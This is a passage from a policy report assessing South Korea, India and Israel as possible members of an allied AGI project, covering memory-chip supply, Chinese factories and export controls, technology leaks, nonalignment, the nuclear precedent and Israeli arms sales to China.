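Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated its third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so the estimate is rough. The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41 per cent of the world's HBM capacity in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 per cent. South Korea's share would therefore stay at about four fifths, whichever company leads.

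Memory is also scarce. According to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand* (Hsiao, 2026), SK Hynix kept 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, so customers paid about five times what its chips cost to make and sell. TrendForce expected DRAM prices, including HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 per cent in the fourth quarter. NAND flash, the slower memory that keeps data when the power is off, is not in shortage, and its price fell in November.

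The bigger the project, the more it needs South Korea. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Micron has 18 per cent of the HBM market, and 18 per cent of those chips is 3.6 million, or 11 times what a developer needs to perform 10²⁷ operations in three months. A project of that size could rely on Micron alone if it had first claim on the company's output. But $1 trillion of data centres, at the estimated cost of Stargate UAE, would hold about 53 million H100-equivalents, and Micron would need many years to supply the memory for them.

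The Shapley value gives the same answer. If the project's value rose in proportion to its memory, the United States could get 18 per cent of the full value with Micron alone and all of it with South Korea. South Korea's Shapley value would be half the difference, or 41 per cent, not far below the 50 per cent a sole supplier would get. If Micron could supply all the memory the project needed, South Korea's Shapley value would be zero.

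Micron is a less secure substitute for South Korean suppliers than one might expect of an American company, because it makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. A war over Taiwan would cut Micron's output and leave the project much more dependent on South Korea.

Seoul would still find it hard to carry out a threat to withhold memory. Chips made up 52 per cent of the country's exports in November 2026, based on figures in Yonhap's *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Selling the HBM to China instead would defy the United States, which extended its export controls to Korean-made HBM in December 2024. The project can also secure memory by contract. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and TrendForce says price caps in such agreements cover about half of all DRAM purchases. Seoul can reasonably ask for good terms, but the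 project does not have to give it a vote for its memory chips alone.

### Factories and customers in China

Samsung makes roughly 40 per cent of its NAND in Xi'an, by common industry estimates. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi and perhaps a fifth or more of its NAND in Dalian. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea, so losing the Chinese factories would not directly stop HBM production. But SK Hynix might have to use Korean production lines for the ordinary DRAM it could no longer make in Wuxi, leaving less capacity for HBM.

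Mainland China bought about a third of South Korea's chip exports in 2024, down from 40 per cent in 2020. Hong Kong, which passes many chips on to the mainland, bought another 18 per cent. In November 2026, 25 per cent of all South Korean exports went to China and 22 per cent to the United States.

The United States can also hurt these factories by restricting the American equipment they use. In 2023 it let the two companies import most of that equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 the Commerce Department gave 120 days' notice that it would end this waiver (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). It intended to license equipment for running existing factories, but not for expanding or upgrading them. The companies now depend on annual licences with quantity limits, according to Nam's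 *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

SK Hynix wanted to fill an empty cleanroom in Dalian and use the profits to help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two NAND plants in New York for about $45 billion. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. The department regarded the Dalian plan as an expansion and did not approve it. Solidigm dropped the New York plants on 4 December, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Falling demand for NAND also contributed to the decision. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment it wants. He notes that China's state-run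 Global Times quickly used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

Congress may tighten the rules further. Lawmakers want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill before the end of the year. The act would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Its effect on Samsung and SK Hynix would depend on the exemptions, but it could also help them by slowing their Chinese competitors (고, 2026, *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*).

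Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment for their NAND plants in China through 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*), and are not preparing to leave the country. They have also tested Chinese chipmaking tools, which cost 20 to 30 per cent less than Western ones, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Switching to those tools would reduce Washington's control over the factories and make the companies depend on Chinese suppliers for spare parts and repairs.

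South Korean chipmakers obey American rules even when they lose business by it. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for more of the advanced chips that foreign factories make for Chinese customers. Samsung then halted some shipments, according to 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026). The customers reportedly included ByteDance and the AI chip unit of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The United States got this cooperation without giving South Korea a vote, but until that month Samsung had been supplying companies that an allied project would be competing with.

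### The THAAD precedent

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The two allies said it was for defence against North Korea, but China objected that its radar could see far into Chinese territory. Beijing never formally announced sanctions, but after the Lotte group gave up a golf course for the missile site, Chinese authorities closed most of its supermarkets in China, usually on fire safety grounds. Travel agencies stopped selling group tours, and the number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. One South Korean research institute put the likely cost for 2017 at 8.5 trillion won, about $7.5 billion.

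China did not restrict South Korean memory chips, which Chinese electronics factories needed, and South Korea's chip exports grew strongly in 2017. That October, Seoul said it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network and would not turn its cooperation with Washington and Tokyo into a military alliance. Chinese pressure had therefore won political assurances, but South Korea kept the THAAD battery that had provoked the dispute.

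South Korea could afford another loss as large as the one from the 2017 THAAD dispute. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about $60 billion, eight times the dispute's estimated cost. But shops, tour operators and carmakers bore most of that cost, and they could again press the government to give way. Memory chips may also be less safe from retaliation than they were in 2017, because China now has a large DRAM maker of its own.

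### The leaks to CXMT

That company, CXMT, got some of its technology from Samsung. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) on an 18-nanometre process for making DRAM, and the process leaked to CXMT in 2016. *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026) reports that the leak caused estimated losses of tens of trillions of won to the South Korean economy and led to a prison sentence of six years and four months.

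Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* reports that a South Korean court found that a 620-step recipe had been taken under a plan called "Project Hefei", after CXMT's home city. Prosecutors said that an engineer had copied hundreds of steps by hand. An engineer surnamed Jeon, who had spent almost three decades at Samsung, testified that the leak let CXMT skip years of research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). In September 2026 a former Samsung manager who was appealing a long sentence admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said that CXMT's process was Samsung's, according to 채's *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (2026). The manager had reason to please the judges, but the admission fits the other evidence.

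The estimated losses depend on how well CXMT has done. 유 puts its share of the world DRAM market at about 5 per cent, and Tom's Hardware puts it at 10. TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026 support the higher estimate. The three leading companies and the three Taiwanese makers it lists hold all but 9.8 per cent of the market, and most of that remainder is presumably CXMT's.

South Korea has toughened its law against leaking technology. An amendment that took effect in 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking the most important technologies abroad from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that the defendant intended it. By September 2026 the country was introducing prison terms of up to 30 years for spying, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Sentences in ordinary cases remain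 much shorter. In August the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had leaked image-sensor secrets while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

Police counted 27 leaks of technology abroad in 2024, up from nine in 2021. Twenty of the 2024 leaks were to China. The rise could mean weaker security or better policing, because the count includes only leaks that were discovered. The time between a theft and its discovery is more informative. Prosecutors brought their first major CXMT case in January 2024, more than seven years after the leak, when CXMT was already selling DRAM in volume. TSMC acted within about two years of its leak in Taiwan. In the CXMT case, South Korea did well at punishing the leak but poorly at preventing it and acting quickly.

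A model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so nobody could copy them by hand, and a data centre can limit how much data leaves the building. But an engineer could write an important training technique on a single page. The CXMT leak is therefore a stronger argument against sharing research methods widely with South Korean companies than against storing encrypted weights in the country.

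The security of South Korea's computer networks is another reason for caution about model weights. In 2025 SK Telecom, a mobile operator that also develops AI models, discovered that hackers had stolen SIM card data for more than 20 million customers. Investigators traced the earliest malware in its systems to 2021.

### What else South Korea offers and wants

About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, so its armed forces have long experience of protecting American military secrets. South Korean companies build their own AI models. In 2025 the government chose five teams to develop a national model, and in January 2026 it eliminated two. One was the internet company Naver, which had used part of a model from China's Alibaba. None of the teams is at the frontier, so the government would give up little by accepting the project's limit on training.

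South Korea has substantial data-centre plans, though it must import nearly all its fuel. SK and Amazon are building an AI data centre in Ulsan, and in October 2025 Samsung and SK agreed to explore sites with OpenAI. Nvidia promised the country more than 260,000 processors that month. As in the Gulf, these companies can cooperate without their governments sharing votes in a coalition.

In 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. In return it got lower tariffs and American support for building nuclear-powered submarines. It still wants a steady supply of AI processors and reliable licences for its factories in China. It has taken part in talks about AUKUS Pillar II but is not a member.

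South Korea's democracy was severely tested in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted to overturn the decree within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. A leader like Yoon could be much harder to stop if he controlled a powerful AI, which is a reason to give members access that the project can suspend quickly. But the response of lawmakers and the court suggests that South Korean institutions would resist a government that abused the technology.

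### The government's policy towards Beijing

President Lee Jae-myung, elected in June 2025, calls his foreign policy pragmatic. In a speech in Washington that August, he said South Korea could no longer rely on the United States for security while relying on China for its economy. He said his country could not act against basic American policy, but had to manage its relations with China because China is so close geographically.

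Lee has since worked to improve those relations. He received Xi Jinping in South Korea in November 2025 and visited Beijing in January 2026, when he called for a full restoration of ties. He also said that South Korea respected the One China policy. This suggests that his government would join an allied project only if it could tell Beijing that the project was not directed against China. Forethought's open invitation to China would help Lee make that argument, while the Special Competitive Studies Project's goal of reaching AGI before China would make it very difficult.

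### Would membership make the exposure worse?

China could put pressure on the project's memory suppliers whether or not South Korea had a seat, because Samsung and SK Hynix would still have factories and customers in China. If South Korea were a member, China could also use those factories to influence a vote or delay a decision.

If China pressured only South Korea, the damage could be limited, because MacAskill's founder rule would let a major decision pass without Seoul's support. China could do more damage by pressuring several founders at once. It accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, according to 葉, and Japanese and German companies also do a lot of business there. If all four chip countries gave in, they could block any major decision.

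The members could make such pressure less effective by agreeing in advance to compensate any member that China punished for the project's decisions. Another loss of $7.5 billion would be small compared with the $150 billion that the eight smaller founders would invest. The United States could also ease Seoul's worries about American policy by replacing the annual licences for running the companies' existing factories in China with longer ones, provided the companies kept HBM and the project's work out of those factories.

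On these terms, South Korea would be a good choice to have a vote and hold one part of the encrypted key. The case for letting it host the newest models from the start, as MacAskill proposes, is much weaker. The project should first inspect each data centre and the company running it, and bar staff who also work at the Chinese factories from its research.

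## India: a large nonaligned power

India has more people and engineers than any other candidate, but the project could get its chips and memory without India. Unlike South Korea, India has no defence treaty with the United States and does not want one. Since independence in 1947, its governments have avoided taking sides between great powers, so India might turn down an invitation to join.

### Nonalignment and strategic autonomy

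Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, said in a radio broadcast in September 1946 that India would try to "keep away from the power politics of groups, aligned against one another". In 1961 the founders of the Non-Aligned Movement excluded countries that belonged to military alliances, or hosted foreign bases, set up as part of a great-power conflict. Nonalignment did allow close ties with one side. In 1971 India signed a 20-year treaty with the Soviet Union that required them to consult if another country attacked either of them.

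Indian ministers now usually speak of "strategic autonomy". Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a security conference in Singapore in 2018 that India's "special and privileged" partnership with Russia was a measure of this autonomy. Foreign Minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar said in 2020 that nonalignment belonged to a particular era, but that India would never join an alliance system.

Neither nonalignment nor strategic autonomy has a legal definition, so what each would forbid is partly inference. Nonalignment would keep India out of Amodei's coalition, whose members would defend one another, but not out of MacAskill's project, which has no defence clause. Strategic autonomy is broader and counts against any obligation that lets foreigners decide whom India trades with or what technology it develops, such as enforcing American sanctions on Russia or not training frontier models.

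### What India has and what it plans

| | In place | Planned or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing power | About 38,000 AI processors by late 2025 | 20,000 more, announced in February 2026 |
| Data centres | Roughly 1.5 GW of all kinds at the end of 2025 | $15 billion from Google, $17.5 billion from Microsoft, $35 billion from Amazon (for all its Indian businesses) |
| Chipmaking | Chip design, first packaging and testing plants | A Tata factory for 28 nm and older chips |
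| Users | About 100 million people a week on ChatGPT in February 2026 | – |

The public processors are part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about $1.2 billion. It subsidises private data centres that rent processors to Indian companies and researchers. The 38,000 processors are of several types and belong to several providers. If they were all as fast as H100s and worked as one machine, they would need about two and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations and just over two years to perform 10²⁷.

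Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, calls computing power the main constraint on Indian AI and notes that India gets it from Nvidia and Google chips. The American data centres would ease that constraint far more than the mission's chips. Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, describes Google's planned site at Visakhapatnam as gigawatt-scale. If it had as many chips per gigawatt as Stargate UAE, it would hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, more than 50 times the mission's stock. But Google decided to build it when India had no seat in any AGI project.

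American companies already employ engineers in India. Mohan cites a figure from the memory maker Micron, that its Indian engineers have contributed nearly 2,000 patents since 2019. Minerals are a weaker asset than American officials suggest. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published in India's World, reports that the country refines less than 2 per cent of the critical minerals it uses, although the State Department praised its capacity to process and refine them.

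India's standing among developing countries is harder to buy. The declaration from India's AI summit in February drew 91 endorsements, including those of the United States and China, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Rami Niranjan Desai of the India Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, argues in ThePrint's *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026) that India's participation keeps Pax Silica from looking like an elite club. India's participation would help an AGI project in the same way, though India often disagrees with the countries it hopes to speak for. In 2025, for example, it distanced itself from a statement by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, that condemned Israel's attack on Iran, according to Chatham House's *Back-to-back BRICS and Quad meetings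 highlight India’s increasingly difficult balancing act* (2025). India would be unlikely to endorse a project in which it had no say, so its standing is the one contribution that might justify giving it a vote.

### Russia, BRICS and quarrels with Washington

Russia supplied 36 per cent of India's arms imports in 2020–24, down from 72 per cent in 2010–14, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2018 India ordered five units of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because it bought the same system, and also imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms-buying agency, but it has never punished India for its purchase. India had no F-35s on which the S-400's radar could collect data, and the United States wanted India's help against China.

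India's joint weapons development with Russia is a more serious problem than its Russian S-400 air defence batteries, which pose little danger to a data centre. The two countries make the BrahMos cruise missile together, and if Indian engineers used the project's AI to improve it, their Russian colleagues could learn from the results.

India's membership of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran, matters less. BRICS imposes few duties, and India keeps its distance from the group's military activities. Although India chaired BRICS in 2026, it declined to join a naval exercise with China, Russia, Iran and South Africa that January, according to StratNews Global's *Why India Did Not Take Part in the BRICS Naval Exercise* (2026).

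Trade disputes could disrupt the project more directly. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. The two governments agreed on a framework for a trade deal in February 2026, but Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026) reports that changes to American tariffs forced them to resume talks. In late November the United States proposed a 25 per cent tariff, which would fall to 17 per cent under a trade agreement (Open Magazine's *India-US Trade Deal ‘Close to Culmination’, Says Goyal*). If India had a vote on the project's major decisions, either government could use that vote to bargain in the next trade dispute.

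In 2023 Canada, one of the proposed founders, accused Indian agents of involvement in the murder of a Sikh activist in British Columbia. India denies this. India also fought a four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, so members that gave India advanced AI might be helping to arm one nuclear power against another.

### AI servers for Russia

The best-documented diversion of AI hardware through India was by Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that it had exported 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August. Each server was designed for eight advanced Nvidia or AMD processors, so together they could hold 8,888. If those processors were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Anthropic would have regulation of large developers start at that threshold.

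The US government imposed sanctions later that month on Shreya and 18 other Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia. India's foreign ministry replied that, as it understood the matter, the companies had not broken Indian law.

That reply is more worrying than the shipments. Companies in many countries evade American export controls, but here the Indian authorities saw no offence to prosecute. India controls exports of sensitive technology under its own list, known as SCOMET, and is not obliged to enforce American sanctions. Desai argues in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework* that this should not change, partly so that India can keep dealing with Russia and Iran. She warns of a "compliance trap" in which the United States punishes an Indian company that has obeyed Indian law.

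India has a much better record with technology that it considers dangerous. It has had nuclear weapons for decades, and its government is not known to have helped another country build them. The project should therefore ask India to make it a crime to re-export the project's chips or technical information without permission.

### The nuclear precedent

India has already negotiated access to a restricted technology without joining the treaty that governs it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967. India refused to sign, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later stopped most sales to countries that did not let international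 inspectors into all their nuclear sites.

By 2008 India was so short of uranium that its power reactors were running at about half capacity. The United States had offered to help in 2005, and after three years of negotiation the suppliers' group agreed to exempt India from its rule. In return, India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, including some still under construction. It promised to follow the group's export rules and not to sell equipment for making bomb material to countries that didn't already have it. It also repeated its voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons, but it refused to make that promise binding by treaty and kept the other eight reactors closed to inspectors.

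| Group | Result for India | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, waiver | Granted in 2008 | Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others, with late doubts from China |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Member since 2016 | Reportedly Italy in 2015, during a dispute over two arrested Italian marines |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, membership | Not admitted since applying in 2016 | China above all, while several others wanted common criteria for states outside the treaty |

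The waiver gave India most of what it needed. India bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, and within five years its reactors were running at more than 80 per cent of capacity. American companies gained less and have still not completed a reactor in India under the deal, largely because a 2010 Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents.

India's membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime did not bring free trade in missile technology. The United States was still easing its rules in January 2025, when the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) announced that changes to missile export policy would reduce barriers to cooperation on commercial space technology. But in 2018 the United States had given India the same easier licensing for many sensitive goods that close American allies enjoy,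 even though India was not a full member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The nuclear deal suggests that India will accept inspections and export rules in return for supplies, even without a vote. It also shows that exceptions can cause problems. Critics said the waiver rewarded India for staying outside the treaty and let it save its own uranium for weapons. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, which had no waiver. If an AI project exempted India from the ban on outside training, other countries would ask for exemptions too.

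Both groups admit members by consensus, so China could keep India out of one and Italy could delay India's entry to the other. MacAskill's draft would avoid this problem by making admission the default.

### Why India signed Pax Silica

India received no invitation to the Pax Silica launch in December 2025, and some Indian commentators worried that it had missed its chance. In January the American ambassador promised an invitation, and on 20 February India signed the declaration and a joint statement on AI with the United States. The Indian foreign ministry cited resilient supply chains, critical minerals, "trusted compute" and AI innovation as its reasons, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026).

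Bhandari sees India's signature as a way to get American AI technology without depending on it completely. The Biden administration had capped India's chip purchases, while Pax Silica promised trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging. If India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, as it has largely kept Huawei out of its telephone networks, it would do so for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request.

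The journalist Bhushan takes the opposite view in *Pax Silica*, arguing that India has chosen a side and subjected its strategic autonomy to the coalition's rules. Bhushan says the first signatories agreed to align their technology with American standards and oversight, and fears that India will supply workers and data while the important development stays in the United States.

The text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* supports Bhandari. It mentions cooperation on enforcing each country's "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, which leaves India's export rules in place. It sets no common standards or limits on AI training, and it creates no oversight body.

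But Bhushan also asked what would protect India's access if relations with Washington soured, and the June 2026 order showed that nothing would. Bhandari had raised the same problem in March, advising the State Department to assure buyers that it would not arbitrarily withdraw the technology.

India's other choices in 2026 also look more like hedging than alignment. It stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa joined. In 2025 it already planned to support discussion of the body without joining, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. Pakistan is a founding member, which must have made joining less attractive to India.

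The San Francisco Declaration, which India signed in November, may test this policy. Business Standard's *India signs US-led Pax Silica declaration to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the signatories want a joint list of technologies that need more protection. If the list included AI servers and India began to block their re-export to Russia, the project would have much better evidence that it could trust India with controlled hardware.

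### Would India stop training frontier models?

India would give up little under a training ban at present. The Indian company Sarvam released a model with 105 billion weights in February 2026. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. If training had used every weight for every token and covered 15 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1 per cent of the limit in MacAskill's draft.

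India would object to the principle of giving some countries special rights. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, called the division between recognised nuclear powers and everybody else "nuclear apartheid". MacAskill's draft would create a similar division between its nine founders and other countries. India has nearly twice as many people as the founders combined, but it would get none of their special rights. The United States could also apparently lower the training limit without India's consent.

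Many Indians also want their country to build its own AI. Gateway House, a think tank in Mumbai, describes a growing demand for "digital swaraj", after the independence movement's word for self-rule. The United States has encouraged this ambition. At the Delhi summit in February, its delegation promoted "sovereign AI technologies" for allies and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It would be awkward for the United States to then propose a treaty that limited which AI models India could train.

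India would therefore probably reject the ban as drafted. It might accept a voluntary promise for a fixed period, such as five years, in return for guaranteed chips, access to the project's models and a vote on any change to the limit. Since 1998 it has kept a voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons. The project would also have some leverage, because India depends on American chips much as it depended on foreign uranium in 2008.

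Inspection would be the hardest part to agree on. India would probably want to keep its military data centres closed to inspectors, as it did with eight of its reactors. The nuclear suppliers could accept that because India already had nuclear weapons. A training ban, however, is meant to prevent anyone else from building AGI, and one closed site with 320,000 H100s could be used to exceed the draft's limit in three months. The project would have to insist on inspecting every site of that size, whoever owned it. The Indian government does not appear to have one yet, so it would give up less by agreeing now than after building one.

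## Israel: AI talent and past arms technology sales to China

Israel has about 10 million people, and an unusually large share of them work in technology. American companies already employ many of the engineers an AI project would want. Israel also sold weapons technology to China for two decades, until the United States made it stop.

### How much AI talent Israel has

Israel's rank in AI talent depends on who is counted. In 2025 it had the highest concentration of AI talent among LinkedIn members, at 2.1 per cent compared with 1.8 per cent in Singapore, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Israel ranks lower in Stanford HAI's narrower count of leading AI authors and inventors. It has about 5,190, or 52 per 100,000 people, which puts it eleventh of the 15 countries shown, behind the United States (65) and far behind Switzerland (110).

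The narrower count is probably the better guide for a project that needs researchers, though it may leave out good engineers who never publish. The United States has 220,520 people in this group, so adding all of Israel's would increase the US total by only 2.4 per cent.

Israel's strengths in chip design and computer security matter more. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion. Nvidia's Israeli engineers help design the hardware that links thousands of processors to train one model. The company had about 5,000 employees in Israel in 2025 and was planning a campus for up to 10,000. Amazon's AI chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company it bought in 2015. Google paid $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company, according to the Israel Innovation Authority (2026), a government agency.

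The project would therefore get much of Israel's contribution by buying American chips and hiring American companies. The Israeli industry association IATI (2025) counts about 430 multinationals in the country, with some 90,000 high-tech workers, or 23 per cent of the sector's workforce. The Israeli news site CTech puts the share at about a third. Israeli companies are also moving work abroad. The share of private Israeli technology companies' employees who work in Israel fell from 69 per cent in January 2019 to 62 per cent in March 2026. CTech reports that most of the growth abroad was in the United States and included research jobs.

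Israel's intelligence services have knowledge about attacking and defending computer networks that the project can't buy from companies. But Washington already gets some of that knowledge through bilateral cooperation. Edward Snowden leaked an agreement under which the NSA gave its Israeli counterpart raw intercepts, although Israel is not in the Five Eyes.

Israel is a poor place for large data centres. It scores badly on energy and infrastructure, according to Ynet's *Israel has the world’s densest AI talent pool*, and it is within range of Iranian missiles.

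### The Lavi fighter

*Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) reports that Israel and China made more than sixty arms deals before 2000, conservatively estimated at $1 billion to $2 billion. The most serious allegation concerns the Lavi, a fighter that Israel developed largely with American money and abandoned in 1987. American officials later concluded that Israel was helping China build a fighter based on the Lavi, with extensive American technology (*U.S. Says Israel Gave Combat Jet Plans to China*, Los Angeles Times). China called the aircraft the F-10, now known as the J-10. The US Office of Naval Intelligence also said that China had acquired American technology through the Lavi (Lopez, Flight International). Israel and China denied it.

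A senior Israeli official admitted that Israel had sold China "some technology on aircraft" under very small contracts. But in January 1995 the State Department said it had found no evidence of an illegal transfer (The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington Investigates Reports Israel Helped China Develop Jet*). In 2013, Evron still described the Lavi transfer as unconfirmed. Israel probably sold China some aircraft technology, but nobody has proved publicly that it passed on American secrets.

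The Los Angeles Times explains that such cases are hard to prove because the accused country can say it changed the American technology or developed something similar itself. The same problem would arise with AI training methods, since a Chinese laboratory that obtained one from a coalition member could claim to have discovered it itself.

### The Phalcon radar aircraft

In 1996 Israel agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne radar system, mounted on a Russian aircraft. The United States feared that the radar would help China in a war over Taiwan. Israel replied that the system contained no protected American technology, which the United States never disputed. Israel also said that it had told the Americans about the deal in advance and received their approval.

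In April 2000 five senior US senators implied that the Phalcon sale to China could cost Israel a large aid package, according to Arms Control Today's *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal*. That month Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, hinted to China's president that the deal would go ahead. Barak cancelled it in July. China, which had already paid $200 million, claimed $2 billion in damages but settled for $350 million, Flight International reported. Israel also sent back the aircraft, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency.

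Israel was selling its own technology, not an American secret, to a country that its main ally regarded as a possible enemy. An AI project could face the same dispute if a member country's companies developed AI products without the project's help and sold them to China.

### The Harpy drones

The Harpy is a drone that finds enemy radars and destroys them by crashing into them. Israel sold China as many as 100 in the 1990s, and China later sent some back. Israel said it was only maintaining them, but American officials suspected an upgrade, perhaps with sensors that could find radars even when they were switched off (Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*). They also accused Israel of violating a monitoring arrangement that the United States and Israel had set up in 2003, according to The Forward.

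Washington responded much more harshly than it had over the Phalcon. It suspended cooperation with Israel on the F-35 (then called the Joint Strike Fighter) and other military projects. It also demanded details of Israel's deals with China and, according to Evron, the removal of senior defence officials.

In August 2005 the American and Israeli governments announced a classified memorandum on future sales. Evron writes that it requires American approval for any Israeli export to China of weapons or dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A Pentagon spokesman said at the time that the memorandum gave the United States no veto, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. The difference may matter little in practice, since some Israeli deals with China fell through while the companies waited for American approval, according to Evron.

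The United States restored cooperation in stages as Israel carried out the agreement. Israel ordered F-35s in 2010, and in 2018 it became the first country to announce that it had used them in combat. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because Turkey refused to give up its Russian air defences.

### Export controls since 2007

Until 2006, one unit of Israel's defence ministry both promoted and licensed arms exports. The government then moved licensing to a new unit, and a 2007 law gave the foreign ministry a formal role in licensing decisions. Israel also adopted the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, but did not join the agreement.

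The defence ministry became stricter than Washington in some respects. Evron notes that it barred Israeli companies from supplying security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, while other Western companies took part.

A later case is more troubling. In December 2021, Israeli prosecutors planned to charge ten people over illegal weapons exports, according to *Israeli defense firms suspected of illegally exporting missiles to China* (Diaz and Cohen, 2021). The Jerusalem Post reported that prosecutors said the suspects had built dozens of cruise missiles, tested them in Israel and secretly sent them to China. These were allegations against private citizens, and Israel's own authorities investigated them. But if the allegations are true, the suspects got large weapons past the controls, and model weights would be far easier to smuggle.

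Export licences also do little to stop engineers from changing jobs. By the early 2010s, Huawei had a development centre in Israel that offered high salaries to experienced engineers and tried to recruit from American companies such as Cisco, according to Evron.

### Chinese investment and its screening

Chinese companies helped expand the ports of Haifa and Ashdod, and in 2017 Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, said that China accounted for a third of investment in Israeli high technology, according to CFR, an American think tank. Washington objected to this growing role, and Israel set up a committee in 2019 to examine the security risks of foreign investments. Chinese investment has since fallen sharply, as figures from INSS's *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel*, a study by a Tel Aviv research institute, show:

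| Year | Chinese investment | Share of all foreign investment | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.63 billion | 6.7% | 59 |
| 2021 | $470 million | – | 47 |
| 2022 | $343 million | About 1% | 42 |
| 2023 | $39 million | 0.12% | 13 |
| 2024 | About $800 million | 3.6% | 19 |
| 2025 | – | – | 5 |

The purchase of one games company accounted for about $700 million of the 2024 total. INSS attributes the longer-term decline to American pressure, screening, the war in Gaza and greater caution in Beijing.

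The screening committee probably had little to do with the fall in AI deals, because it reviews few of them. Israel tightened the rules in October 2022, but the government's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2022) limits the committee to investments that already need a regulator's approval, in areas such as banking, energy, transport and communications. A Chinese fund would not normally need such approval to buy part of an AI start-up. The committee must also agree unanimously to give an opinion, which the regulator may ignore.

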